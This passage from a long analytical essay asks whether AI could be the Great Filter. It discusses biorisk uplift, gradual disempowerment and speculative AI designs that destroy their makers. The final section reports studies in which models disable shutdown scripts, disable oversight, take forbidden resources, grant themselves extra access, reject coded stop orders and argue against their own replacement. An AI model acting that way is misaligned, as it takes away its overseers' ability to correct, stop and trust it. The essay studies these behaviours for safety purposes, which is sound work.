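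AI could increase E by giving more people the necessary skills. If it multiplied E by ten, the median lifetime would fall to about 70 years, and the risk would reach 5 per cent in about five years instead of about 51. The AI needs no goals for this and can do exactly what its users ask, but at least one user has to want a catastrophe or cause one by accident. AI could also lower E by helping to develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, since Sotos counts only people whose attacks would get past the available defences.

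Whether civilisations have a median lifespan of 700 years or 70 matters a good deal for the Great Filter. If the median is 700 years, a quarter of them last at least 1,400 years, which might be long enough to settle other planets. Only about one in a thousand lasts even 700 years if the median is 70.

Sotos goes further and argues that the model could account for the whole filter. In the 700-year case, only one civilisation in 10<sup>24</sup> would still be communicating after about 56,000 years, and the visible universe has about 10<sup>24</sup> stars by Sotos's estimate. But this assumes that all civilisations have the same E and P for the whole period. If one in a thousand finds a reliable defence, one in a thousand will still be there after 56,000 years, however quickly the others died. The strength of the filter therefore depends on how hard the danger is to escape, which we can't learn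 from the model.

The model also assumes that every attack succeeds. It counts a civilisation as dead once it loses the ability to communicate across space, though some of these civilisations might recover. Both assumptions may make the filter look stronger than it is.

### Whether AI is giving more people the means

The best evidence on whether AI multiplies the number of capable people comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block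 dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69 per cent against 55 per cent, and they tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource.

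So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. E may not rise by the same factor, because a person also needs materials, a way to spread the pathogen and a reason to do it. If E rose by a factor of 1.4, Sotos's median would fall from 700 to about 500 years. A factor of 2.6 would lower it to about 270 years, but the trial gives no support for a factor of ten.

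Later studies show much larger effects on work that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, though it made no clear difference on a test with long written answers. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or exceeded experts at tasks that combine biology with programming. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. If robots can take over more of the manual work, the lack of practical skill that held back the novices will matter less.

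Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this evidence and conclude that AI currently helps more with digital than with physical tasks. They also report a later analysis that contradicts this conclusion, on the grounds that people exaggerate how hard the practical skills are to learn. Chan and colleagues add that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than a novice, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Sotos's estimate of how many people might become capable was based on people with even more training. A trial with novices could therefore miss much of any increase in E.

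The trial's models are also more than a year old, and there is little public evidence on how much the newest ones help in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's maker Reflection, describes a trial that compared how well two recent models helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. This trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models. We can't yet rule out a factor of ten for current or future AI, but nobody has demonstrated one.

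### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Sotos's model begins once a dangerous technology exists. In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026), a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and neural networks, is more concerned about AI discovering new ones. He gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they believed to be inert took part in the reaction. These very capable scientists had overlooked a deadly fact about nature, and Nielsen suspects that there are others, perhaps including "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap technologies that could end humanity.

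Nielsen argues that we can't understand nature deeply without gaining the power to misuse that understanding. Researchers who want viruses to deliver gene therapies, for example, must learn to control properties that also make viruses dangerous. A superintelligence could make such discoveries many times faster than people do, while defences would still depend on slow-moving institutions. This would be true even if the superintelligence always did what its users intended. Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire with fire-resistant materials, alarms and inspections, not by making safe matches. On this view, an AI that escapes human control is only one possible cause of ruin.

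Developers can train an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen argues that others can easily undo this training. One research group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. This argument is weaker for models that stay on their developers' computers, where outsiders can't retrain them. Even then, the protection lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model or builds one without safeguards.

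The largest uncertainty is whether cheap recipes for ruin exist. Nielsen thinks it very likely that they do, but acknowledges that people's intuitions depend heavily on their backgrounds and that a few examples rarely change them. Fire also supports a more hopeful conclusion, because societies have learned, at great expense, to live with it even though it is cheap, destructive and available to everyone.

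If such recipes exist, they would fit the requirements for a late filter unusually well. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so any civilisation that learned enough physics could find a recipe based on them. A pathogen would be less universal, because it has to suit the biology of its victims. It would also leave their machines intact, and those machines might carry on without them if they could maintain themselves.

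### Losing control to many systems at once

People could also lose control without a war, a pathogen or any other single disaster. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It is much easier to train an AI to improve something we can measure than something we care about. Police can count reported crimes, for instance, but not all crimes. An AI trained to reduce the number of reported crimes might do so partly by discouraging people from reporting them.

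At first, people notice such problems and correct them. As AI takes over more decisions, the gap between the figures and reality becomes harder to see, and the organisations that should notice it rely on AI that improves their own figures. In the end, people can no longer steer society towards what they want. This can happen without any system planning to take over, although each system needs a target. Christiano's essay also describes a more sudden failure, in which some systems learn to seek influence and eventually stop cooperating with people. That failure requires AI with something like goals of its own.

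In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses on the processes that AI systems take part in rather than on individual systems. Some processes are hard to stop because they don't depend on who carries out each part. In Critch's main example, companies automate their management, and competitors have to do the same or lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too quickly for anyone to follow. By the time people realise that this "production web" isn't serving them, they depend on it for their basic needs and can't shut it down. It gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air, until nobody can survive.

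Removing one company from the web would achieve little, because another would take its customers. Aligning one company's AI with its owners would also achieve little, because the AI might do what they want, which is to stay in business, and still contribute to a result that none of them wants.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025, explains why institutions might stop serving people even if no AI is hostile. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people can influence them by striking, leaving or refusing to obey orders, as well as by voting. As AI becomes able to do people's work better and more cheaply, institutions need them less, and this influence declines. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous and content, as do some governments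 that depend on oil revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People may struggle to use the state to control an economy that no longer needs them, because those who control the economy can influence the state. AI that produces most news and entertainment can also influence what people ask for. This can happen without anyone intending it, as managers, officials and consumers each reasonably choose the better or cheaper service.

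In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, problems such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken a society over many years, until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. None of these problems requires an AI with goals, and most of them already exist on a smaller scale. Kasirzadeh's story ends in collapse, whereas Critch's ends with machines still running after their makers have died, so the two outcomes would leave very different evidence for astronomers to see.

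The weakest step in all these accounts is the one from dependence to permanent loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate may keep the right to overrule decisions, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Most people in rich countries depend on farmers, but this has not given farmers control over them, because buyers can turn to other farmers. Dependence on AI might be different if all the available systems had the same faults, or if people had lost the knowledge they needed to judge them. So far there is more argument than evidence about how often this would happen.

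### How well-behaved systems could do worse as a group

Critch's account also assumes that systems can together produce a result that none of them is aiming for. Rivera and colleagues' wargames contain a small example. With every model in every scenario, the eight countries tended to build up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed and the rules rewarded disarmament with greater political stability. The researchers suspect that the models equated military spending with security. But they had given some of the countries conflicting aims and didn't test a single agent acting for all eight, so we can't tell how much of the arms race came from having separate agents.

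Separate agents could plausibly make things worse, because an agent working for one person has less reason to consider how its actions affect everyone else. If several agents each draw as much water as their own users want, they may empty a well that a single agent acting for all the users would have rationed. Critch's production web has the same structure, with companies in place of users.

Agents that work for the same company could fail the way committees do, if each leaves it to the others to check for problems. The company could try to prevent this by making one agent responsible for safety. This remedy may be harder to apply across all the world's companies and governments, where the danger is greatest, because no one has the authority to make one agent responsible for them all.

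### Whether competition brings the maximiser back

Competition explains why people would keep handing over control even when they could see the danger. It also raises the main objection to using these accounts to explain the empty sky. Companies that reinvest their profits tend to grow, and those that don't tend to fall behind. The same may be true of states and of AI systems that can be copied. Eventually, most of what remains will be whatever was best at growing, and the economy as a whole will behave like a maximiser even though nobody designed it to. Hanson made the same point about crabgrass, which spreads without having any purpose. An AI-run economy should therefore spread into space and be just as visible as a single AI that wanted to expand.

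The objection is to the assumption that a catastrophe without a power-seeking AI must also be one without expansion. If Critch's machines keep competing after everyone has died, some of them may eventually leave the planet. The objection doesn't show that any individual AI must have goals, since a production web could use up the Earth's resources even if each system in it only filled orders.

This assumes that the competition continues. It could end if one company or government defeated the rest, or if the main powers agreed to limit their growth and could enforce the agreement. AI might make enforcement easier, because it can monitor far more activity than human inspectors. Without competition, an AI-run economy could stagnate for a very long time. But every part of it would have to stay under control, because a single part that broke away and kept growing would restart the competition.

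Competition also rewards growth only if it pays off soon enough. Suppose one company spends a fifth of its income on an interstellar probe that will bring no return for 500 years, while its rival spends the same amount on factories. The rival will probably have taken over the market centuries before the probe produces anything. So competition could favour companies that never expand beyond their own planetary system, even if doing so would eventually be worth far more.

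But this only slows expansion. Factories and solar collectors in nearby space might pay for themselves within years, so competition could still push an economy to expand beyond its home planet. Once machines can operate on asteroids, some may gradually move outward to find unused material, without any plan to cross the galaxy. Even if few machines tend to move outward, those that do could fill a large region over millions of years, because they would meet no competition there. The objection is strong if an AI-run economy can last that long.

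An economy might not last nearly that long, because competition doesn't reward caution about the distant future. A company that saves money by having no spare parts or backup power may do well for decades and then fail in the first serious crisis. If its competitors have made the same savings, they may all fail together. Competition would then have helped to cause an accumulative catastrophe of the kind Kasirzadeh describes. If the machines still depended on human technicians or a worldwide supply chain, growth would stop when these were gone.

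Gradual loss of control could therefore be a late filter only if nearly every AI-run economy either broke down before its machines could maintain themselves or came under an authority that permanently prevented expansion. Competition makes breakdown more plausible but permanent restraint harder to achieve.

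## AI that replaces its makers but does not spread

An AI that took over its planet and then stayed there could permanently prevent a civilisation from expanding. Some writers think machines commonly replace the species that built them and then last for billions of years without spreading. This would explain why we see no signs of other civilisations only if nearly every such AI stayed at home, or at least out of sight, because a few exceptions could fill a galaxy.

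### Why machines might stay at home

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio (2024), in *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, argue that chemistry limits living brains in ways that don't apply to electronic minds, which may therefore overtake us within a century or two and then persist for billions of years. If the same thing happens elsewhere, most alien intelligence is probably electronic. Natural selection favoured organisms that competed well, but Rees and Livio expect machines to develop without it, so the machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all" and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". They also wouldn't have to kill their makers, who could merge with them or gradually die out.

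"Need not" is much too weak a claim to explain the empty sky. Rees and Livio also expect the machines to leave their home planets, and suggest they may prefer zero gravity, especially for building massive structures. They recommend looking for Dyson spheres, which would surround a star to collect much of its energy. They also think we won't be able to understand the machines' motives, which makes it hard to be confident that nearly all of them would choose not to spread.

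In 2010 Hanson used the word "unambitious" for an AI that would stay at home because its goals give it nothing to gain from matter and energy elsewhere. He argued that if the Great Filter is our main reason to expect a catastrophe, we should worry much more about unfriendly AI that is unambitious than about unfriendly AI in general. An ambitious AI also seems much easier to design than a friendly one, so he suggested that designers should perhaps make ambition their first priority. Doing so would do little to protect the designers, because the empty sky is evidence that ambitious AIs are rare but is not evidence that they spare their makers.

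The astrophysicist Sergey Popov attributes the AI's failure to spread to its rationality rather than to limited values. In a May 2026 article, which Ivliev summarises, Popov argues that civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they delegate more and more strategic decisions to AI. If the motive for expanding across the galaxy is mainly prestige or romance, a rational AI would abandon the project. The race to the Moon, for example, was largely about prestige, and nobody has landed there since 1972.

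But rationality only helps an agent choose the means to its goals. A rational AI would give up expansion that brought only prestige and pursue expansion that served its goals, so whether it spreads depends on what those goals are.

To destroy its makers deliberately, an AI also needs a reason to remove them. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), which is addressed to unfriendly AI, claims that such an AI has several instrumental reasons not to exterminate humanity. For example, an AI that still needed people for electricity and repairs would endanger its own goal by killing them. An AI with modest aims has little to gain that could outweigh this risk. The designs below might all refrain from spreading, but they differ in how much reason they would have to attack anyone.

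### An AI that wants 1,000 paperclips

Suppose an AI wants to have 1,000 paperclips and maximises its certainty of having them. Like Bostrom's AI that makes 32 paperclips, it never finishes, because it can always use more resources to check again. If the chance of a mistake starts at 1 per cent and each recount halves it, ten recounts reduce it to about 0.001 per cent, and an eleventh still helps a little. If 99 per cent certainty is enough for the AI, it stops before the first recount.

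The AI that stops at 99 per cent has no obvious reason to attack people, since it can buy paperclips from them cheaply. It might have one if it saw a 5 per cent chance that its makers would switch it off before it had the paperclips, because it would then be only 95 per cent certain of success. An attack on its makers would be good enough only if it was at least 99 per cent likely to work, and ordering the paperclips sooner would be much easier. However, a satisficer is indifferent between all plans that are good enough, so its goal does not rule out taking over the world if that is one of them. It might also build a maximiser to get the paperclips for it, and the maximiser might not stop once it had them.

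The AI's reason to expand depends heavily on how long it must keep the paperclips. To be 99 per cent sure of still having them in a thousand years, it must keep the risk of losing them to about 1 in 100,000 per year, and for a billion years, to about 1 in 100 billion. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth roughly once every hundred million years, so the AI would benefit from defences in space, and perhaps a second store of paperclips around another star. A satisficer can therefore have good reason to expand unless its goal has a time limit or allows for losses.

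### An impatient AI

If an AI discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, something it gets in 100 years counts for about 0.37 of its full value, and something it gets in 1,000 years for about 0.00004. By Bostrom's argument about discounting, however, the AI only has to compare what each probe launch uses with what it yields, and some stars are fairly close. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would reach Alpha Centauri A, the nearest star similar to the Sun, in about 440 years, and whatever the AI gained there would count for about 0.012 of its full value.

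That is a heavy discount, but the Sun takes only about a tenth of a trillionth of a second to give off as much energy as Ivliev's 10-kilogram probe carries. Even an AI that counted only the first year of a similar star's output would have to discount the future by about 10 per cent a year before the energy spent on the launch outweighed the return. This leaves out the work of building the probe and the time it needs to build collectors when it arrives, and it assumes that the AI has a use for so much energy. Still, a low discount rate would not be enough to stop an AI from launching probes.

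A very impatient AI probably wouldn't spend decades preparing a takeover. But if it saw a chance to take over quickly, it would hardly care that the power stations might fail later without human technicians. At a discount of 10 per cent a year, a breakdown 50 years away matters only about half a per cent as much as one today. Such an AI might destroy the people it depended on and stop working long before it could build a space probe. It would also have little reason to expand in self-defence, because asteroids and alien rivals are mostly dangers of the distant future.

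An impatient AI is therefore a more plausible late filter than the paperclip satisficer. People might well build one, since training a system on short tasks is cheaper than training it on long ones. But they also want help with projects that take decades, and if a civilisation built both kinds, the patient AI might be the one that remained.

### An AI that controls its own reward

A system that came to value its training reward as an end in itself could seize the computer that calculates the reward and set it as high as possible. It would then have no reason to do the work its makers wanted.

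If an AI tampered with its own reward and stopped working, its makers would notice and try to repair it. If it was weak, they would succeed. A more capable system might wait until it could defeat them before tampering with its reward. Unlike the paperclip satisficer, it would have a motive to attack its makers that follows directly from its goal, because they are the most likely to take its reward away.

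What the AI would do after replacing its makers depends on exactly what it values. If it wants the highest possible reward for as long as possible, it has to protect its hardware from anything that might damage it. If the reward has no upper limit, the AI also needs more memory, because each extra binary digit doubles the largest number it can store. It could keep turning planets into memory for as long as it found new ones.

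An AI that only wants a high reward at this moment can stay where it is and let its power supply fail. But then it has no reason to kill its makers, who threaten only its future reward. To kill them and then not spread, it would have to care about the future enough to see people as a threat, but not enough to worry about asteroids or the death of its star. Some AIs might fall within that range, but it is hard to see why nearly all of them would.

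### An AI that cares about one place

An AI whose goal concerns a single place has a straightforward motive for removing people, because they live there. If it wanted to restore its planet's forests and oceans to their pre-industrial condition, for example, its makers would be a constant obstacle.

It would also have no use for a backup around another star. New paperclips can replace lost ones, but a copy of the Amazon rainforest elsewhere would not be the Amazon. This removes one of the main reasons for sending interstellar probes.

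Bostrom's point that such an AI might collect material elsewhere for its defences still applies, but the AI may not need to go far. It could use telescopes and a small fleet of spacecraft to find and deflect asteroids without leaving its planetary system. Other civilisations would be harder to defend against. If nearly every AI stayed in its own system, there would be little threat, but an AI couldn't be sure of this without looking. If it cared about its planet's condition millions of years from now, it might send probes to watch nearby stars or to stop rivals from developing there.

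Of the four designs, this one best combines a motive for destroying its makers with a reason to stay near home. Giving AI local tasks, such as running a city or defending a country, is also fairly natural. But most of these tasks are meant to benefit the people who live in the area, so the AI would have to be badly misaligned about people but correctly aligned about the boundaries of its task.

### Walton's reply

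The Earth scientist Craig Walton thinks this scenario is contrived. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a reply to Rees and Livio, he argues that an AI aggressive enough to eradicate its creators would be unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. AI could explain why we see no alien civilisations only if both things happened every time.

Walton also disputes the assumption that machines would escape natural selection. Things evolve if they vary, pass on their differences, and some do so more successfully than others. They don't have to be alive or even copy themselves. Developers already produce many variants of AI systems and keep the ones they prefer, and copying is still imperfect. A machine that could build copies of itself would probably evolve too, and the variants that spread most would become the most common. People could also build simple self-copying machines that weren't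 intelligent enough to decide against expansion.

An AI might know all this and try to keep its copies identical. Walton replies that the speed of light would make this very difficult across a galaxy. Copies in distant regions would learn different things, and news of the differences would take thousands of years to travel between them. Each copy would also have to adapt to the energy and materials it found. Walton concludes that an AI determined to avoid evolution could not expand at all.

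One reader objected that evolved creatures do what worked for their ancestors rather than try to maximise their spread, and their ancestors never flew to the stars. Walton answered that colonising space had not been adaptive until now, but that nothing would really stop something adapted to living in space from colonising it. Another reader suggested that space is so hostile that colonising it might itself be the Great Filter, even for machines. Walton pointed out that machines are already leaving the solar system, and said an AI unable to colonise space would no longer be frightening.

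That last remark goes too far. An AI could release a pathogen or start a war without being able to build a factory on an asteroid. But Walton is right that we can't assume an AI powerful enough to defeat a civilisation and then run a planet would never be able to leave it.

Walton sees two better explanations for the empty sky. One is that advanced AI destroys itself as well as its makers. This would probably have to happen before either had left the planet, because distance makes it harder for any one disaster to reach everyone. The other, which Walton prefers, is that we are the first civilisation in the galaxy to get this far, and Walton cites research suggesting that Earth is unusual in several ways. In that case, as with any early filter, we can learn almost nothing from the empty sky about how dangerous AI is.

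The objection that this scenario is contrived is strongest if the AI kills its makers because it wants ever more resources. It is weaker if the AI kills them because they threaten it or are in its way, since it has no reason to stay aggressive once they are gone. The objection doesn't apply if the AI replaces its makers peacefully, as in Rees and Livio's account, because there is no aggression to explain.

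### Whether one system could prevent variation

A single dominant AI could also avoid the evolution that Walton describes. Natural selection needs variants that can reproduce, and an AI in full control of a planet could decide which machines may copy themselves. It could also make copying more accurate. If it stored three copies of every binary digit, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and went by the majority, it would get a digit wrong about three times in a trillion. More copies would reduce errors further.

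Even accurate copies diverge as they learn from their surroundings, so the AI would also have to inspect them. This is feasible on one planet, because a signal can reach the far side of Earth in less than a tenth of a second, but getting an answer from a copy around even the nearest other star would take more than eight years. Walton's argument about the speed of light therefore gives an AI that values control a reason not to spread to other stars.

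But its control would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance every million years that a self-copying machine escapes the AI's control and leaves the planet. The AI then has about a 37 per cent chance of preventing any escape for 100 million years, and about a 0.004 per cent chance for a billion. Unless the AI broke down first, its planet would almost certainly produce an expanding population of machines eventually.

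Perfect control of one planet would answer Walton's argument about evolution there, but not the older objection that a single AI choosing to spread from elsewhere would be enough.

### Ivliev's quiet expansion

An AI that replaced its makers might neither stay at home nor transform the galaxy. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), simulations based on the Drake equation produced a Milky Way dominated by AI in most cases. The paper suggests that such an AI would see unrelated living beings as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study them. That could explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why we see no machines, since an AI with no interest in us wouldn't necessarily be hidden.

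Ivliev proposes a kind of expansion that would be much harder to see. He agrees with Popov that a rational AI would have little use for a galactic empire, but thinks at least some AIs would still want backups. A civilisation confined to one planetary system can lose everything to a war, a natural disaster or a fault in its own AI. Small probes could carry its scientific knowledge, machine designs and genetic information to other stars and study living planets there. The probes could lie dormant for long periods, communicate rarely and stay away from inhabited worlds.

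Ivliev states the condition for making backups as:

pV > c

Here p is the probability, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy the civilisation if it had no backup elsewhere. V is the value it places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups use. A civilisation that used 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 500 times as much as humanity uses now, could launch one slow 10-kilogram probe a year with about one seven-billionth of its energy. If it valued its survival as much as its whole energy budget, even a tiny risk of catastrophe would justify the launches.

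The formula works less well for some of the AIs described above. V is close to zero for an AI that cares only about one place or about its own reward, because a copy elsewhere would preserve nothing it values. A very impatient AI would give little weight to a catastrophe that may be hundreds of millions of years away. The formula also omits the risk that a probe becomes a rival. Because launching probes takes so little energy, this risk might matter much more than the energy to an AI that did value a backup.

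Ivliev therefore expects limited copying instead of unlimited growth. One probe a year for 10,000 years could visit each of the roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion stations within a few million years. The civilisation would inspect them and keep the ability to shut them down.

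Walton's argument about evolution is a serious problem for this plan. An order to shut down takes a century to reach a station 100 light years away. A faulty station that ignored its limit and kept building probes would leave more descendants than the stations that obeyed. Over millions of years, a quiet expansion could become an uncontrolled one, so an AI cautious enough to expand quietly might prefer not to expand at all.

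Ivliev also considers the suggestion that advanced civilisations turn inward and devote themselves to efficient computing. He replies that they could put most of their resources into computing and still spend a tiny share on probes.

Quiet probes would be easy to miss, and astronomers have barely looked for them. Even so, Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for their apparent absence is that no old, stable civilisation within reach of us ever developed machine industry that could maintain and extend itself in space. He roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. On this view, AI could still be the Great Filter, but only if it ruined civilisations before their machines could operate without a home planet.

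## Whether today's AI systems seek power: tests and incidents

An AI could replace its makers only if it tried to, and researchers can partly test whether AI systems tend to try. For years after Omohundro described the chess robot, nobody had a suitable system to test. Developers then created such systems by giving language models access to files, email and other software and setting them tasks with many steps.

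The results could support three claims, which roughly follow Thorstad's steps from useful power to catastrophic power. The weakest is that models use whatever means help with a task, even forbidden ones. A stronger claim is that they seek more power than the task requires. The strongest is that they would seek power without limit. An AI could endanger its makers even if its power-seeking had limits, but the visibility objection depends on something close to the strongest claim.

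### Models that prevented their own shutdown

In 2025 the research organisation Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. o3 still interfered in 7 of 100 runs when Palisade explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run.

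Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda soon proposed that the models resisted shutdown because the instructions were ambiguous. A model told to finish some problems and also to accept a shutdown halfway through may put the problems first when its user cares more about the shutdown. The drop from 79 to 7 fits this explanation well. In October 2025 Palisade repeated the test with instructions that put accepting shutdown above everything else. Most of the models resisted less but did not stop entirely, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of o3's behaviour, but it explains Grok 4's poorly.

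Even Grok 4's behaviour supports only the claim about useful means, because staying on would let the model finish the maths problems and it had nothing else to gain in the experiment.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies like these with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Such stories thrilled researchers until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. In his longest sequence, of 16 signs, Nim asked for an orange over and over.

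Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that researchers studying whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals rely too much on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, and rarely say in advance what would count as evidence. They think these researchers also tend to describe what models do in words that assume beliefs and desires. They want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

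In one study, Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal at all costs and then gave them a chance to disable the system overseeing them. According to Chin, OpenAI's o1 tried to do so in about 5 per cent of tests. Without the forceful instruction, the figure fell below 1 per cent, so most but not all of the behaviour depended on the researchers' wording.

An anecdote can show that a behaviour is possible, but to find out why a model does it, researchers have to change one condition at a time.

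### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team's cloud service was about to slow down because the team was running out of credits. The model could reduce the team's usage and ask for a bigger budget, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with a machine's shutdown controls.

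Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers mainly used programs that checked what had changed on the computer, so the results depended little on how anyone interpreted the model's reasoning.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, each taking it in about 17 per cent of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In about 18 of the 86 runs the rules allowed the shortcut, so the models broke the rules less often than they took the shortcut.

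The differences between versions are more informative than the average:

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |

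The two versions that allowed the shortcut differed only in whether it helped, and the models hardly ever took it when it didn't. This is good evidence that the models take such shortcuts partly because the shortcuts are useful. But an agent that weighed the rules against the importance of success should have broken them more often when success was critical, and the models did not.

In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the transcripts confirmed, the model tried the approved procedure before taking the shortcut. In one version of the cloud task, the model GLM-5.1 reduced the team's usage, found that it was still 500 credits short, and took 500 credits from another team. It wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

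GLM-5.1 took exactly what it needed for its task. If it had been gathering resources because they are useful for almost any goal, it would have had a reason to take more. The example fits the claim that AI systems acquire what is useful for their task, but not the claim that they seek power beyond it.

Two simple measures also made shortcuts less common. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

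### Access beyond the task

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested directly whether models seek more power than a task requires. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer, and each was supposed to use only the access its work needed. For example, a model might have to create an account that could only read certain files. If the model also gave itself permanent administrator rights, that counted as power-seeking.

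The models completed 2,800 tasks, in runs of ten. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After this review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than power-seeking, because it had started on later tasks in the queue by guessing what they involved. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had not flagged, so they may have missed a few cases. The judge did catch obvious cases, flagging all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power.

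In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. This did not make power-seeking more common, as the judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks with this warning alone and 2 per cent with no warning. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the warning. When its score was too low, it went back to repair earlier tasks and openly said that this was why.

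These low rates exclude refusals to stop work, which many people would count as power-seeking. During the runs, the researchers sent the model an emergency message, with an agreed code, telling it to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these messages, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Azarm and colleagues counted this separately as resistance to changing goals, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of power-seeking is very low only if we exclude these refusals.

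The models' stated reasons make the refusals hard to classify. Claude suspected that someone had stolen the code and forged the message, and GPT-5.2 asked for a verified order. A human administrator might reasonably be suspicious too. But people can't rely on being able to stop a system that treats a genuine order as a forgery, whatever its motive.

### Arguing against one's own replacement

A test that asks models for an opinion found much higher rates of self-preservation. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. They put each scenario to a model twice, casting it once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. They counted it as self-preservation if the model favoured keeping the old system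 in the first role but replacing it in the second.

The rates for 23 models ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and 13 models were above 40 per cent. Models often mentioned the risks and costs of switching when they were the old system and dismissed them when they were the new one. When asked to judge as neutral outsiders, models tended to reach the same verdict as they did as the proposed replacement, so most of the bias came from judging as the system about to be replaced.

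This is probably not the self-preservation Omohundro had in mind. His chess robot avoids being unplugged because nobody else will win its games. If an AI's goal is to serve a company and a better system is available, that goal gives it a reason to step aside. A model that objects may value keeping its position for some other reason, or it may be arguing for the side it was given. Arguing also broke no rule, and the new system was on average only about two percentage points better, so there was usually a case for either choice.

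The model's answers also depended heavily on the wording and on how much it reasoned. The rate for one version of Qwen3-30B fell from 76.6 per cent to 32.1 per cent when the researchers told it to accept replacement. The rate for a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 33.2 per cent to 19.7 per cent when they told it that it was being evaluated, so some of the improvement with reasoning may come from recognising the test. A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used the names and scores of real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced, even by some models with worse scores.

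### How the behaviour changes during training

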